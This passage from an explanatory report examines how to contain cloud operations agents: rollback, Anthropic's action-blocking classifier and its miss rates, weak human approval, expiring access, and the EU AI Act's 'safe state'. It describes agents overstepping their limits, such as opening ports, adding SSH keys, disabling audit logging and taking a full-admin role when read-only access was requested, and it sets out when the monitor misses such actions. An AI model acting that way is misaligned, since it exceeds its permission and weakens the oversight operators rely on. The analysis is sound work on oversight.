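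That doesn't work if the agent and a colleague have changed the same setting. A colleague might replace the agent's wildcard policy with a narrow one at 14:40, and restoring the original policy would break the backup again. A careful undo program would first check that each setting is still as the agent left it, and leave the decision to a person if it isn't. Planarian and STRATUS avoid the problem by assuming that nobody else changes the same systems, which is rarely true of a company's cloud account.

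### Blocking a change beforehand

Blocking a change before it happens avoids the need to roll it back. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, which is a language model, can block an agent's proposed actions. Its default rules cover the new SSH key and the disabled logging in the backup example. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use those explanations to get an action approved.

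A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reconsiders the flagged actions. In Anthropic's March 2026 results, the second check cut the share of 10,000 ordinary actions that were wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine, while the first check alone missed 6.6%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

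In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. An operator who types "do whatever it takes to fix the backup" might cause the same mistake.

Small miss rates add up. If the invented agent tried its policy, port, key and logging changes under a classifier that missed each with a probability of 17%, the chance that at least one got through would be

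1 − 0.83⁴ ≈ 53%.

This assumes that the misses are independent. They probably aren't, since one misread instruction could excuse all four changes.

Human approvers did far worse in a later experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

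Adding human review to the classifier would have reduced the misses only from 116 to 110, because the testers refused just 6 commands that the classifier had allowed.

The comparison may be unfair to operators, because the testers weren't working on their own systems and an engineer approving a change to a live database has more to lose. People also review some kinds of request more carefully than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. A company might get better oversight by asking an operator to approve one repair plan instead of 50 commands. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

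The August article also describes a case very similar to the 14:05 storage policy. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and the classifier blocked the action.

Blocking an agent's actions can cause it to stop. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control to a person, or ends the process if it is running without a user interface. If the process ends, an agent that had already opened a port would have no chance to close it, so a company that blocks dangerous actions still needs access that expires or a way to roll back changes.

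### How many companies use expiring access

Few companies seem to rely on just-in-time access, which gives people powerful permissions only when they need them and withdraws them afterwards. *New Study*, a press release from CyberArk, which sells tools for managing such access, reports a November 2025 survey of 500 US technology workers. Only 1% said their organization had fully implemented just-in-time access, and 91% said at least half of their privileged access was always on.

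Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) specifically covers AI agents and other non-human accounts, though Delinea also sells access management products. Of 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, 35% said their organization used long-lived credentials for these accounts, 17% used just-in-time authorization, and 8% used access that exists only briefly. These figures are consistent with CyberArk's 1%, because a company can use just-in-time access for some accounts without having fully implemented it.

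Both vendors benefit from making adoption look low, but Delinea's respondents gave a practical reason for low adoption. Although 73% agreed that permanent access for agents and other non-human accounts increases risk, 74% said they needed it to keep services running. The failed backup in the 30-minute example shows why they might worry about removing it.

### What the EU's "safe state" might include

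Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able, where appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state".

Most operations agents probably fall outside this rule. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components used in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. The Act's introductory text gives fire alarm controls in cloud computing centers as an example, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity. An agent that controls those alarms could count as high-risk, while one that repairs an ordinary company's backups probably wouldn't.

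An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act doesn't define "safe state", and the term has at least three plausible readings for an operations agent the Act covers. On the narrowest reading, the agent only has to stop without causing danger, for example by leaving a valve half open. A broader reading includes the agent's access, since an agent that can still log in or start again hasn't fully halted. The broadest also includes the effects of the agent's changes on other systems.

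| What the agent left behind | Agent only | Agent and its access | Agent and its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own working tokens | Not included | Revoke | Revoke |
| An SSH key it can still use | Not included | Remove | Remove |
| A broad policy on another program's role | Not included | Not included | Restore, if misuse could harm people |
| A port open to the internet | Not included | Not included | Close, if misuse could harm people |
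| Audit logging turned off | Not included | Not included | Turn on, if the gap could put people at risk |
| A password in a repository | Not included | Not included | Rotate, if misuse could harm people |

The wording favors the narrower readings, because the system itself must come to a halt in a safe state. But the purpose of Article 14 supports the broadest reading, because oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a policy that exposes patients' records creates such a risk even after the agent has stopped. No reading could sensibly require a stop button to recover missing log entries or erase copied passwords.

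Under the broadest reading, grants might not expire soon enough. In the 30-minute example, the agent halts at 14:22 but the port stays open until 14:39. A provider would have to argue that 17 minutes is proportionate, or make the stop button cancel every outstanding grant at once. An issuer like the one Parkinson and colleagues propose could do that, because it already tracks every lease.
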